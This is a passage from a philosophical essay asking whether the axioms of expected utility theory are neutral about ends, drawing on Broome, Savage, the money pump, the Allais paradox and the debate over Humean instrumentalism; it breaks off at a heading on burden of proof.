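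Some of these axioms are more questionable than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. Continuity seems to fail for people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, although the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Critics have also challenged transitivity and independence, but we can suppose for now that reason requires all four.

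Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if one can give each outcome O a number u(O), its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

and A ≼ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B). The numbers are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents the ranking in this way, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

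The theorem takes a person's whole ranking of lotteries as its input and gives utility numbers as its output. The ranking already includes a ranking of the outcomes themselves, because an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery. In economic theory, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, one thing has more utility than another by definition if and only if the person prefers it. So, although it is easy to imagine otherwise, people don't first find out how much utility a thing has and then prefer it accordingly.

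The letters A, B and C in the axioms can stand for any outcomes. Each axiom requires only that a person have some ranking or that parts of the ranking be consistent with each other. If a ranking satisfies the axioms, swapping two outcomes throughout it gives another ranking that does too.

### Two agents and a saucer of mud

Suppose there are three possible outcomes: a sick child is cured, nothing changes, or the agent gets a saucer of mud. (The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used the mud in *Intention* in 1957 as an example of something that is hard to understand anyone wanting for no further reason.) Two agents each choose between nothing changing for certain and an even chance of the cure or the mud.

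| | Child cured | No change | Saucer of mud | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | gamble |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | no change |

Agent 1 gambles because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is more than 0.4. Agent 2 declines because 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. Agent 2 wants the mud but will not take an even risk of curing the child to get it.

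The middle numbers come from the agents' attitudes to lotteries. "No change" has a utility of 0.4 for agent 1 because agent 1 is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the cure and a 60 per cent chance of mud. Agent 2 is also indifferent between the two, so "no change" has a utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for agent 2. If the chance of a cure rises above 40 per cent, agent 1 accepts the lottery and agent 2 refuses it.

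Both agents satisfy every axiom. Each of agent 2's utilities is 1 minus agent 1's, so agent 2's ranking is the reverse of agent 1's. A ranking that satisfies the axioms still satisfies them when reversed, because completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence don't depend on which end of the ranking is preferred.

The economist Peter Hammond thinks this shows how little the axioms cover. In *Rationality in Economics*, he says that the theory of consumer demand has largely reduced rationality to consistency, so that any ordering seems acceptable. He replies that true rationality requires more than consistency, since "one should not minimize what it is rational to maximize". By that standard, agents 1 and 2 cannot both be fully rational. Hammond has himself derived consistency conditions from assumptions about how people should choose in a series of decisions, so one can evidently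 do this kind of mathematics and still believe that rationality requires more.

We can infer little about what the agents care about, even from the size of the numbers. Multiplying agent 2's utilities by a thousand changes none of that agent's choices, so the 1 in the mud column does not mean that agent 2 wants the mud as much as agent 1 wants the cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who identically rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, as well as lotteries over them. Yet Cardiff may be a dream holiday for one of them and only the least bad option for the other.

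### Adding a rule about mud

Agent 2 satisfies every axiom while preferring mud to a child's recovery. The conclusion that the agent is therefore rational, and that there is nothing irrational about this preference, depends on the exhaustiveness premise, which holds that reason requires nothing beyond the axioms. That premise is not part of the theorem.

If we add a fifth rule, that a cure must rank above mud, agent 1 obeys it and agent 2 doesn't. The theorem covers every ranking that satisfies the four axioms, including those that also satisfy the fifth rule, so it still holds for every agent who obeys all five, and its proof doesn't change. Each of these agents has a utility function, unique up to its unit and zero point, that gives the cure a higher number than the mud.

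Logicians use this method to show that one statement is independent of others. The four axioms imply neither the rule about mud nor its negation, because agent 1 satisfies them and obeys the rule, while agent 2 satisfies them and breaks it. Someone who thinks agent 2 is irrational can therefore use utility theory without contradiction, and so can someone who thinks agent 2 merely has unusual tastes. Even if we declared agent 1's ranking the only rational one, the theorem would still be true of everyone who had that ranking.

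The demonstration is trivial, since any theorem about all triangles is also true of the red ones. But the argument from the theorem to the thesis about reason works only if the theorem excludes rules like the one about mud, and it clearly doesn't. A defender of the thesis can still object that the fifth rule is arbitrary and that nobody has explained where its authority comes from. That is a serious challenge, but it concerns what reason requires, and the defender would have to argue for it without relying on the theorem.

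Theorists include some axioms because the proof needs them, and they never meant the list to match exactly what reason requires. Mongin (2000) notes in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality* that economists usually treat continuity as a technical requirement, at least where no risk is involved. Standard textbook writers do not call people irrational for ranking options on one criterion and using a second only to break ties, although such a ranking is not continuous. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey admitted about a condition in his own version of the theory, "The axiom is there because we need it." Leonard Savage excluded people who do not care at all what happens to them because he considered the case imaginable but uninteresting.

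Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility*, separates axioms of coherence, such as transitivity, from axioms of structure, which require a person to have a complete ranking of a rich enough range of prospects. Anyone whose preferences maximise expected utility must satisfy the axioms of coherence. Proving that a person's preferences maximise expected utility also requires the axioms of structure, but utilities could correctly measure the strength of a person's desires even if that person failed to satisfy them. If theorists include one condition because a proof needs it, their omission of another may show only that the proof doesn't need it.

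### Savage and the comparison with logic

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the probabilities are given with the lotteries. Savage wanted a theory for people who have to judge the probabilities themselves. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) gives the example of a man finishing an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among such acts satisfy a somewhat longer list of axioms than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, one can derive from them both a utility for each consequence and a probability for each state of the world.

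For Savage, a consequence can be anything the person could care about, including money, life, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. So he does not assume that people are selfish. He also does not ask whether the six-egg omelette in his example is worth having.

Savage distinguishes two readings of his axioms. On the empirical reading, they predict what people will do, though he thought they did so crudely. On the normative reading, they are a "logic-like criterion of consistency", and he said he would use them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". When he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable in much the same way as when someone pointed out a contradiction in his beliefs. On reflection he always found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences, but the axioms did not determine which one.

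Savage's comparison with logic helps to explain how a theory can recommend a way to choose without assessing ends. Suppose someone argues that all whales are fish, that Moby Dick is a whale, and that Moby Dick is therefore a fish. A logician who knows nothing about whales can certify that this argument is valid, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But the first premise is still a mistake, and zoologists can explain why. Similarly, one can certify that agent 2's preferences fit together without implying that nobody can be mistaken about mud.

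The comparison shows that a theory of consistency can look the same whether or not the things it tests are open to other kinds of criticism, so the fact that utility theory doesn't assess ends isn't evidence about whether ends can be mistaken. Nor does the comparison itself show that they can be. Zoologists have methods of finding out about whales that everyone agrees work, but a Humean disputes whether there is any comparable method of finding out what is worth wanting.

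Savage's theory is as permissive about beliefs as it is about desires. Savage writes that he thinks it more probable that snow will fall in Chicago in May 1994 than that Adolf Hitler is still alive. Someone with the same information who thought the opposite, and bet accordingly, could satisfy all of Savage's axioms. A few strict subjectivists about probability conclude that such a person is not being unreasonable. Most people think the evidence about Hitler's death makes the belief unreasonable, however well it fits with the person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats desires and beliefs alike, describing decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Anyone who infers from the theory that no desire is unreasonable in itself should, to be consistent, infer the same about coherent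 beliefs.

Savage suspected that something besides taste affects people's decisions, and that people can no more argue about it than about taste. So he seems to have taken it for granted that tastes are beyond argument, but he says this in passing, and none of his proofs depends on it. In the same paragraph he writes that he does not know whether anyone could add further principles of much consequence to his own. He also imagines a critic who reasons impeccably but breaks the axioms because they go against his taste. Savage admits that he doesn't see how he could really refute this critic, and can only report his own discomfort with inconsistency. This suggests that he did not think his axioms were the whole of practical reason.

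### Utilities that change with evidence

In the usual treatment, a person who receives new evidence changes her probabilities but not her utilities. This looks like Hume's division between reason, which responds to the world, and passion, which doesn't. But the formal theory also allows her to update her utilities.

The axioms apply to a person's preferences at one time. Someone with agent 1's utilities on Monday and agent 2's on Tuesday satisfies the axioms on both days. Theorists add a separate rule for changing probabilities, which replaces the old probability of each state with its probability given the evidence. They could also add a rule for changing utilities. For example, a client might give a life of sailing a high utility, then a lower one after a month at sea. If the work was harder than she expected, a theorist can record this as a change in her probabilities. If she expected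 everything that happened but finds that such a life matters less than she had supposed, it is more natural to record a change in her utilities. The axioms permit both descriptions and do not settle whether either change was reasonable.

The arithmetic of expected utility allows theorists to represent even the effect of ordinary evidence as a change in utilities instead of probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks a child is equally likely to have infection X or infection Y, and has one drug for each. Curing the child has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0, so each drug has an expected utility of 0.5. A test then raises the probability of X to 0.8, which changes the expected utility to 0.8 for the X drug and 0.2 for the Y drug. Theorists can get the same results by leaving both probabilities at 0.5 and changing the utility of a cure to 1.6 if the child has X and 0.4 if the child has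 Y, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

This would be a perverse way to describe the doctor, who cares just as much about curing a child of Y as before. But it is perverse because of how we understand beliefs and desires, not because of anything in the formula. So a Humean who thinks that evidence bears only on beliefs needs a philosophical argument for that view, such as Hume's claim that passions do not represent anything.

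### What the numbers measure

How neutral utility theory is about ends also depends on what "utility" means. In ordinary English, as Broome points out in *Utility* (1991), the word means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. If utilities measured pleasure, the theory would hardly be neutral about ends, since giving an outcome a high utility would already be a kind of recommendation. Economists later redefined utility as a number that represents preferences, and theorists still disagree about what, if anything, the number measures.

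On one view, which Wedgwood calls formalist, the utility function is only a compact description of how the person ranks things. Saying that agent 2 gives mud a utility of 1 only reports agent 2's preferences. A description of preferences can't be irrational, so on this view the claim that no utility function is irrational is true, but almost empty, because the preferences described could still be irrational.

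Others think that utilities measure something real in a person's mind, namely how strongly she wants things. The theorem then gives a reason to think that strength of desire is measurable, at least in a rational person. On this view it makes sense to ask whether agent 2 is unreasonable to want mud so much, but measuring the desire won't answer the question. In the same way, one could measure precisely how much a man hates his neighbour without learning whether the neighbour deserves it.

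Utilities can also measure goodness. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, applies the mathematics that economists developed for preferences to what is better than what. A ≼ B now means that B is at least as good as A, whatever anybody prefers. If this relation satisfies the axioms, the same theorem yields numbers that represent it. Broome allows that what is good for a person may depend on her preferences, but holds that it doesn't always. One of his aims, set out in the opening chapter, is to connect the value of equality among people with the value of avoiding risk.

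On this last reading, if a cure is better than mud, agent 2's numbers represent a false theory of what is good rather than an odd taste. The axioms don't reveal the error, just as logic doesn't reveal the error about whales, but Broome's whole project assumes that a theory of what is good can be wrong. Darwall argues that the formal results hold equally well whether the ranking comes from desires or from what is worth preferring. The second use is more than a bare possibility, since Broome has written a book that relies on it.

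The choice between these readings affects the advice that agent 2 gets. Wedgwood assumes that a rational choice maximises an expected value of the form

P(S₁)V(A, S₁) + P(S₂)V(A, S₂) + … + P(Sₙ)V(A, Sₙ),

where P(S₁) is the probability of state S₁ and V(A, S₁) is the value of option A in that state. He then asks what V should be. Philosophers he calls neo-Humeans put in the strength of the agent's preferences, and agent 2 should then refuse the gamble, as before. Wedgwood himself argues for a neo-Aristotelian view, on which V is a kind of objective goodness. Suppose that agent 1's numbers happen to be the correct measure of how good the three outcomes are. Then the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 against 0.4, and agent 2 ought to take it. The two sides use the same formula and disagree about whether reason has anything to say against agent 2's ends.

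People go wrong when they switch between these meanings without noticing. If utility is defined as a representation of preference, agent 2 gets the most utility from mud. If "utility" is then taken to mean a person's good, it seems to follow that mud is best for agent 2, even though the theory includes no judgement about ends. Broome thinks that economists have often been misled in roughly this way, and that philosophers have recently begun to copy them.

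He gives a more technical example of the same confusion. Even when a person always prefers what is better for her, her utilities need not measure how much better it is. Suppose one unit of some benefit for certain is better for her than an even chance of two units or none, because risk itself is bad for her. If she prefers accordingly, the utility of one unit must be more than halfway between the utilities of none and two, although the amount of benefit is exactly halfway. Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951. One could square every utility and describe the person as maximising the expected value of the square root. Agent 1's utilities would become 1, 0.16 and 0, and agent 1 would choose as before. So the theorem gives no reason to think that "no change" is 40 per cent of the way from mud to a cure in goodness rather than 16 per cent. Harsanyi, however, insisted that these utilities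 show how much importance people attach to their various goals. Broome replies that Harsanyi was relying on the ordinary meaning of "utility", when the theory defines the word only by its role in representing preferences.

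## Whether consistency requirements judge ends after all

Unlike a rule that a cure must rank above mud, the four axioms of utility theory seem not to assess ends, since they concern only how a person's preferences fit together. But checking whether preferences satisfy the axioms requires first specifying the options they rank, and it is hard to do that without taking a view on what is worth caring about. If it is impossible, then step 2 of the inference, that the formal theory limits ends only by consistency, needs at least an amendment.

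John Broome raised this difficulty in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In his terms, a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some sets of preferences are irrational together, for example because they are intransitive or because a person's preferences about means don't match her preferences about ends. Anyone who accepts both the exhaustiveness premise and step 2 is a moderate Humean. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome says the essay uses decision theory to state precisely the idea that reason assesses only means, and to show that this idea cannot be sustained.

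### Maurice and the mountains

Broome gives the example of Maurice, who is choosing how to spend a holiday. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. Transitivity then requires him to prefer home to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go to the mountains. He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains would be cultured rather than cowardly.

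Maurice seems to know what he is doing, so it would be awkward to call him irrational. He can escape the charge of intransitivity by pointing out that "home" covers two different outcomes. One is staying at home after turning down Rome, which he likes. The other is staying at home after turning down the mountains, which makes him a coward. His ranking is then

home (after refusing Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (after refusing the mountains),

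where ≻ means that he prefers the first to the second. This ranking has no cycle in it.

But anyone can do the same. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she splits A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C", her cycle becomes a ranking. If she splits B and C too, she has six outcomes, and each appears in only one of her three choices. "A rather than B" is compared only with "B rather than A", for example, so no two comparisons share an outcome. Transitivity restricts preferences only when comparisons share an outcome, so it rules out nothing if people may divide outcomes however they like.

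A moderate Humean therefore has to disallow some divisions of outcomes. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) explains two ways Broome suggests to do this, which have much the same effect. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people divide outcomes as finely as they please, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing the mountains, and cowardice makes an outcome worse, Maurice may rank his two ways of staying at home differently.

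Suppose that Maurice had ranked them differently only because "mountaineering" has more letters than "Rome". We would want to say that his preferences were simply circular. But then we would have to claim that it is irrational to care about the length of the name of a holiday one has refused. A Humean can't claim that, because it would mean criticizing a preference in itself, however well it fits with the person's other preferences. So Broome concludes that a Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

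### Letting the agent's own desires decide

The natural reply is that Maurice himself should settle which differences matter. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, hopes that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, because he finds the Humean view very attractive. On his proposal, as Filipović describes it, we ask Maurice to imagine a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. He can never face this choice, since he thinks staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, but he can still have a preference about it. His new ranking puts cowardice-free home above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must prefer cowardice-free home to mountaineering. If he says he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive after all, and we can establish this without deciding whether cowardice is bad.

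People can fail this test. Savage reversed one of his preferences when he found a cycle in them. If he had cared about which option he was turning down each time, he could have counted the same option as a different one depending on the alternative, and kept all his preferences. Presumably he didn't care, so his preferences were inconsistent given his own desires.

Filipović thinks the test is still too weak. His example is Herb, an investor who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb's only objective is a higher return, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb can easily have the imaginary preferences that Dreier asks for. He may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" to Volkswagen, for instance. He therefore passes the test, as could anyone else with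 a cycle of actual preferences.

But the example is less damaging to the Humean than it looks. The return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares the broker mentions. So if a higher return is Herb's only objective, at least one of his three preferences doesn't serve it, and a Humean can criticise him for choosing means badly. If he also wants, for its own sake, to avoid buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen, he has a second objective, which a Humean has to accept. That is no harder than accepting agent 2, who prefers a saucer of mud to a child's recovery, and a Humean already does that.

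A related reply is that the theory applies only once everything the agent cares about has been described, so nobody can make cyclic preferences consistent by splitting the outcomes afterwards. Savage asked for such descriptions. Filipović points out that this requirement doesn't change Herb's case, because if Herb cares which shares he is turning down, a full description of his options already includes that fact.

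These replies keep the theory neutral about ends, but they make violations of transitivity harder to detect. On Dreier's proposal, transitivity restricts a person's attitudes as a whole, including attitudes to choices that nobody could ever face, and no pattern of actual choices is enough to violate it. An economist who works only from observed choices, as Samuelson proposed, therefore needs an extra assumption to show that anyone is intransitive. To call a shopper's choices intransitive, the economist has to assume that the shopper doesn't care what else was on the shelf. This assumption is about the shopper's psychology, and its truth doesn't depend on whether any end is good or bad. The economist judges an end only if the shopper does care and the economist replies that this isn't worth caring about.

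Broome's solution is difficult to apply. Filipović imagines that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It seems impossible to say whether feeling silly justifies treating this as a different outcome without first deciding whether it is rational to care about feeling silly. Filipović takes this as an objection to Broome. It could equally support him, since he claims that we cannot avoid such decisions, which can be true even if they are difficult.

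Filipović prefers to count "home" as a single outcome and to give up the idea that transitivity binds everyone in every situation. Maurice could then take the first holiday he finds acceptable. This avoids judging his ends, but only by weakening the theory, so it doesn't help someone who hoped that its axioms were the whole of practical reason.

### A cycle of trades

Many philosophers defend transitivity with the money pump, an argument that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. According to the argument, a person with cyclical preferences will pay to end up where she started. Suppose a woman prefers sailing to golf, golf to gardening and gardening to sailing. She has $100 and a year's membership of a sailing club. A dealer offers her three swaps, at a dollar each, among the sailing membership, a golf club membership and a year's use of a garden.

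| Swap | She gives up | She gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sailing and $1 | gardening | $99 |
| 2 | gardening and $1 | golf | $98 |
| 3 | golf and $1 | sailing | $97 |

She accepts each time because she prefers what she gets, even with the fee. After 33 rounds she has her original membership and one dollar.

In *Rational choice*, Ahmed describes a version of this case, due to Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which foresight doesn't help the woman. She knows that she will have exactly three opportunities to swap, one a day, and she cares only about what she has at the end. On the third day she will accept the swap whatever she holds, because every swap leads to something she prefers. Suppose that she accepted on the first day and now holds the garden. If she refuses on the second day, she will end up with golf and $98. If she accepts, she will end up with sailing and $97, which she prefers.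 On the first day, she can work out in a similar way that refusing would lead to golf and $98, and accepting to sailing and $97. So she knowingly accepts all three offers and pays $3 for the membership she already had.

Mongin objects that this defence assumes people want to keep their money. That is a fair objection to the example as stated, since a hermit with no use for money could hand over his last dollar and reasonably think he had lost nothing.

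The best reply is that the dollars stand for whatever the person values. As Filipović notes, the dealer could ask for anything the victim would rather keep. If the hermit values prayer, the dealer can charge him a minute of prayer for each swap, and he will end up where he started with less time to pray. The charge must be small enough not to outweigh the benefit of the swap, and Filipović points out that assuming such a charge exists is a substantial assumption about the person's preferences. With that qualification, the argument relies on the victim's own end, so Mongin's objection doesn't show that people who use the money pump impose an end on anyone.

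Maurice, who holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip, poses a harder problem. He pays the dealer a little to exchange it for a ticket to Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. The dealer then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Refusing now would be cowardly, so he pays to go, and ends up where he started with less money. Broome doesn't think this makes Maurice irrational, because the dealer's offer turned a pleasant stay at home into a cowardly one. It is as though the dealer "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him".

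Filipović replies that the dealer used no trick or secret knowledge, only Maurice's preferences, and that if the money pump has any practical point, it should be to warn people against trades like these. But the dealer's profit can't settle whether Maurice was inconsistent. The dealer treats "home" as one commodity that changes hands, while Maurice thinks he lost something when the offer arrived. To decide whether he paid for nothing, we first have to decide whether home after refusing the mountains is the same outcome as home after refusing Rome, which is the question the money pump was supposed to help us avoid.

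### The Allais paradox

The same question arises for independence, the axiom that a comparison between two options does not depend on a chance of the same outcome that both share. Mongin reports that the prizes in Allais's original version of his paradox were 100 million and 500 million French francs. A common modern version uses dollars and a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
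|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer option | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In the first choice, many people take the certain million over the gamble. In the second, most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Each of these preferences seems sensible, but no utility function over amounts of money fits both. Let the utility of $0 be 0. Taking the safe option in the first choice implies

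u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), and so 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m).

Taking the riskier option in the second choice implies

0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m).

These contradict each other, as the table shows. Within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option a person takes. If we cover up that column, the two choices are identical.

A defender of the theory can reply that the table leaves out something that people care about. Perhaps winning nothing is much worse for someone who has turned down a certain million. Let the utilities be 0 for winning nothing in the ordinary way, 1 for $1 million, 1.2 for $5 million and −2 for winning nothing after giving up a certain million. In the first choice, the risky option now has an expected utility of

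0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99,

which is less than the safe option's 1. In the second choice, the riskier option has 0.12 and the safer one 0.11. Both popular choices now maximise expected utility.

A liking for certainty can also make the two choices consistent. Suppose that losing always has a utility of 0, but a guaranteed million has a utility of 1.05 and a million won by luck has a utility of 1. The safe option then has an expected utility of 1.05 and the risky one has 0.89 + 0.12 = 1.01, while the second choice is unchanged.

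Only a particular kind of regret removes the contradiction. Someone who takes the riskier option in the second choice and draws ticket 100 also knows that she would have won a million by choosing differently. If she regretted every draw on which the other option would have won her more, she would regret ticket 100 equally in both choices, and the contradiction would return. She must mind having given up a certainty, or be more disappointed to lose when she had a 99 per cent chance of winning something.

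Here the theorist does for the gambler what Maurice did for himself. If a theorist may add whatever feeling fits a person's choices, independence forbids no pattern of choices. If the theorist may add only feelings that are worth taking into account, someone has to judge which those are. And if the theorist adds only what the person actually cares about, some people will make Allais's choices without the required feelings. A person who cares only about the money and still makes these choices is not obviously doing anything wrong.

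### Whether a taste for certainty is an end

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks whether such a person fails to take suitable means to her own ends. The requirement at issue is separability, the idea behind independence. It requires that what a gamble pays in some circumstances contribute to its value in the same way whatever it pays in others. For example, if I am deciding whether to cycle or take the train, my preference between them given rain should not depend on what either would be like in dry weather.

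The most promising argument for separability uses a series of choices. Thoma imagines Frieda, who makes Allais's choices when she has to decide in advance. Now suppose she decides only after learning whether the winning ticket is in the range 1 to 89 or 90 to 100. If it is in the higher range, she can have $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. This decision is the same whether the lower tickets would have paid a million or nothing. If she takes the certain million, then in the second problem she has in effect accepted an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which is the gamble she rejected at the start. She would have paid a small fee to be bound in advance to the riskier option, even though she was free to choose it later without paying.

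Thoma thinks that this looks irrational only because people switch between two ideas of what Frieda's ends are. Suppose her attitudes to gambles are among her ends, so that she wants a secure prospect for its own sake and not only for the money it may bring. If the gambles open to her at each moment determine her ends at that moment, she does nothing wrong by taking the certain million when the time comes. If the gambles she faced at the start determine her ends, she should take the risk, as she originally preferred, and again she does nothing wrong. Hammond's argument from series of decisions requires her to meet both standards at once, but Thoma finds no account of her ends that would give her a reason to.

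On the second idea, only outcomes are ends, and gambles are means to them. Frieda then does make a mistake if she pays a fee to bind herself, because she could have had the same outcomes without the fee. But Thoma argues that she can avoid the mistake without changing her preferences. So instrumental rationality doesn't require separability on either idea.

If attitudes to gambles can be ends, as the first idea allows, it becomes difficult to defend even the principle that one should not choose an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Someone who wants security badly enough could prefer a certain $10 to a coin toss that pays $11 or $12. Thoma gives a more appealing example, in which I toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. I could add extra candy, at no cost to me, on condition that the friend on my left wins. I may decline because I want both friends to have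 a chance of something equally good, even though adding the candy would make no result worse.

For this reason, Thoma advises anyone defending expected utility theory as an account of instrumental rationality to count only attitudes to outcomes as ends. This settles which of a person's attitudes are open to criticism without judging that security is a bad thing to want. But an adviser who calls Frieda irrational has assumed that a secure prospect is not something she may want for its own sake, and she might disagree.

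### Ends that no means could suit

Ahmed arrives at a similarly permissive view from a different starting point. He wants an account of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change that they could recognise as a reason, if they were intelligent enough. He doesn't argue that rationality has to be like this, only that it is one natural way to think about it. His definition is that a person chooses rationally if, in any series of decisions, her choices lead only to outcomes that she would have accepted if she had chosen directly from all the outcomes available. In symbols, for every series of decisions T,

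C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*),

where T\* is the set of all outcomes she could reach in T, C(T\*) is the set of those she would accept in a direct choice, and C\*(T) is the set of those that her step-by-step choices may lead to.

This definition of choosing suitable means also rules out some combinations of ends. Ahmed describes a guest who, given two amounts of wine, always takes the larger, but who would choose exactly one glass if all amounts were available. At a party, the host offers her one glass and, if she accepts, a second. If she refuses the first glass, she gets none. If she accepts it, she will also accept the second, because two is more than one. Either way, she fails to get the one glass she wanted. No means could suit her ends in this situation, so her ends are at fault, and this judgement doesn't depend on any opinion about wine.

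Yet the definition allows some cyclical preferences. Suppose that the woman who prefers sailing to golf, golf to gardening and gardening to sailing would accept either sailing or golf if she could choose from all three. No matter how someone divides the three into stages, at least one branch includes golf. If that branch offers golf alone or with gardening, she gets golf. If it offers golf and sailing, she gets sailing. She would have accepted either at the outset, so she can always get something acceptable to her by taking a branch that includes golf.

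Suppose the woman offered the dealer's three swaps looks at everything she might end up with and would accept any result except sailing with $97. She can avoid that result by refusing the first offer, since she then has only two opportunities left and can't pay all three fees. She went wrong before because she compared the results of accepting and refusing two at a time, and Ahmed sees no argument that would persuade her to reason that way rather than look at the whole range. Ahmed agrees that it is odd to accept golf from a list that includes sailing when one prefers sailing to golf, but denies that it is irrational, since nobody can show her a series of decisions that frustrates her own ends.

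The definition also permits some strange ends. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Ahmed answers that the man may have no reason for his preference but doesn't need one, just as nobody needs a reason to prefer avocado to broccoli. If rational criticism has to work by the man's own standards, Ahmed is right. Parfit would deny that it has to, and the definition can't settle the dispute, because Ahmed built his answer into it.

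### How far this is from neutrality

Step 2 is true if we let the agent decide everything. We let Maurice say which differences matter to him and Frieda say whether she wants security for its own sake, then check only whether their attitudes are consistent. But consistency then requires much less than it seemed to, and we can no longer call people irrational simply because their choices are cyclical or because they make Allais's choices. A theorist who wants to criticise those choices whatever the person cares about has to rule that some differences don't matter. Anyone who accepts both such rulings as part of decision theory and the exhaustiveness premise should conclude that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which is the opposite of step 4.

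Even so, these rulings would exclude rather few ends. Broome's principle concerns whether two outcomes differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them, but it doesn't determine which one. A ruling that the day of the week is not such a difference would make the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays irrational, because he would have to care equally about the same pain on any day. Agent 2 could still consistently prefer a saucer of mud to a child's recovery, because the two obviously differ in ways that matter and the principle allows a preference for either.

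## Whether consistency is all that reason requires

Agent 2 prefers a saucer of mud to a child's recovery. We can conclude that this preference is not contrary to reason only if reason requires nothing beyond consistency and suitable means. Without this exhaustiveness premise, we can't learn anything about reason from the fact that utility theory doesn't evaluate ends, just as we can't learn geography from a spelling checker that accepts "Paris is in Peru".

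The premise that reason cannot judge final ends is easily mistaken for a much milder view, which Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, calls the traditional view of reason. On this view, people use reason to draw inferences, weigh evidence and trace causes. They obviously use these abilities to find means to their ends, but Piper points out that it does not follow that reason cannot judge the ends themselves. That conclusion follows only if one says that being rational *consists in* finding efficient means, which already assumes that reason has no other use.

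Piper finds the consequences of the further claim hard to believe. The billionaire Howard Hughes spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films, avoiding human contact and accumulating land and money. John Rawls imagined a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Either man could pursue his ends efficiently, but Piper thinks the ends are plainly irrational.

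A defender can explain some of these cases away. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot, and notes that the merit of this view depends on what counts as an end. For him, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased by the thought of it while fully and vividly aware of what it involves. He suggests refining this to what would please her when she is sober and undisturbed. Hughes might well fail that test, and if so, he was not serving his ends. The man who counts grass could pass it, and Rawls accepted that counting grass would be good for such a man if he enjoyed nothing else.

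Instrumentalists can also criticise an end for interfering with a person's other ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. If this is hopeless, but wanting it keeps taking up time that her other ends need, then she has an instrumental reason to stop wanting it. This criticises her having the end in her circumstances, and would not apply to someone whose mother made such a relationship possible. Hubin says that a Humean cannot find any ultimate end irrational in itself, and that to demand this of a theory is to demand that Humeanism be false. That is fair, but Piper's examples still matter, because most people's judgement about the man who counts grass is some evidence against the premise. Its defenders need an argument that outweighs that evidence.

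### Who bears the burden of proof

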